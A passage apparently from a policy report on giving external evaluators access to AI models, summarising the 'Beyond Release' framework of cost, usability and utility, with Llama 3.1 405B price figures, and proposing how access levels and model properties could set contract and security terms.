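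Access tiers also leave things out. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) moves from a single ranking to three broader questions: what a model costs to run, how easy it is to use, and how useful it is for a given purpose. Its figures for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, show why cost matters. Running the model on one's own hardware took at least eight graphics processors, costing about $200,000 in total, while a hosted copy cost $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens.

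Solaiman and colleagues also consider the number of people with access, because it affects how well anyone can manage misuse. Their approach describes more fully who can use a model, but it has no levels to write into a contract, and prices go out of date quickly. It is more useful for deciding whether to release a model than for handling an evaluator's request.

A developer can combine a ladder with a list of properties by stating the access level in the contract, so the evaluator knows what to expect, and using the properties to set security conditions. A helpful-only model at AL1 would keep that label, but its missing safeguards would trigger vetting and a sealed environment. Someone at the company would have to fill in an extra form honestly for each request. A developer can overstate the risks to justify refusing access, or understate them to release a model sooner.
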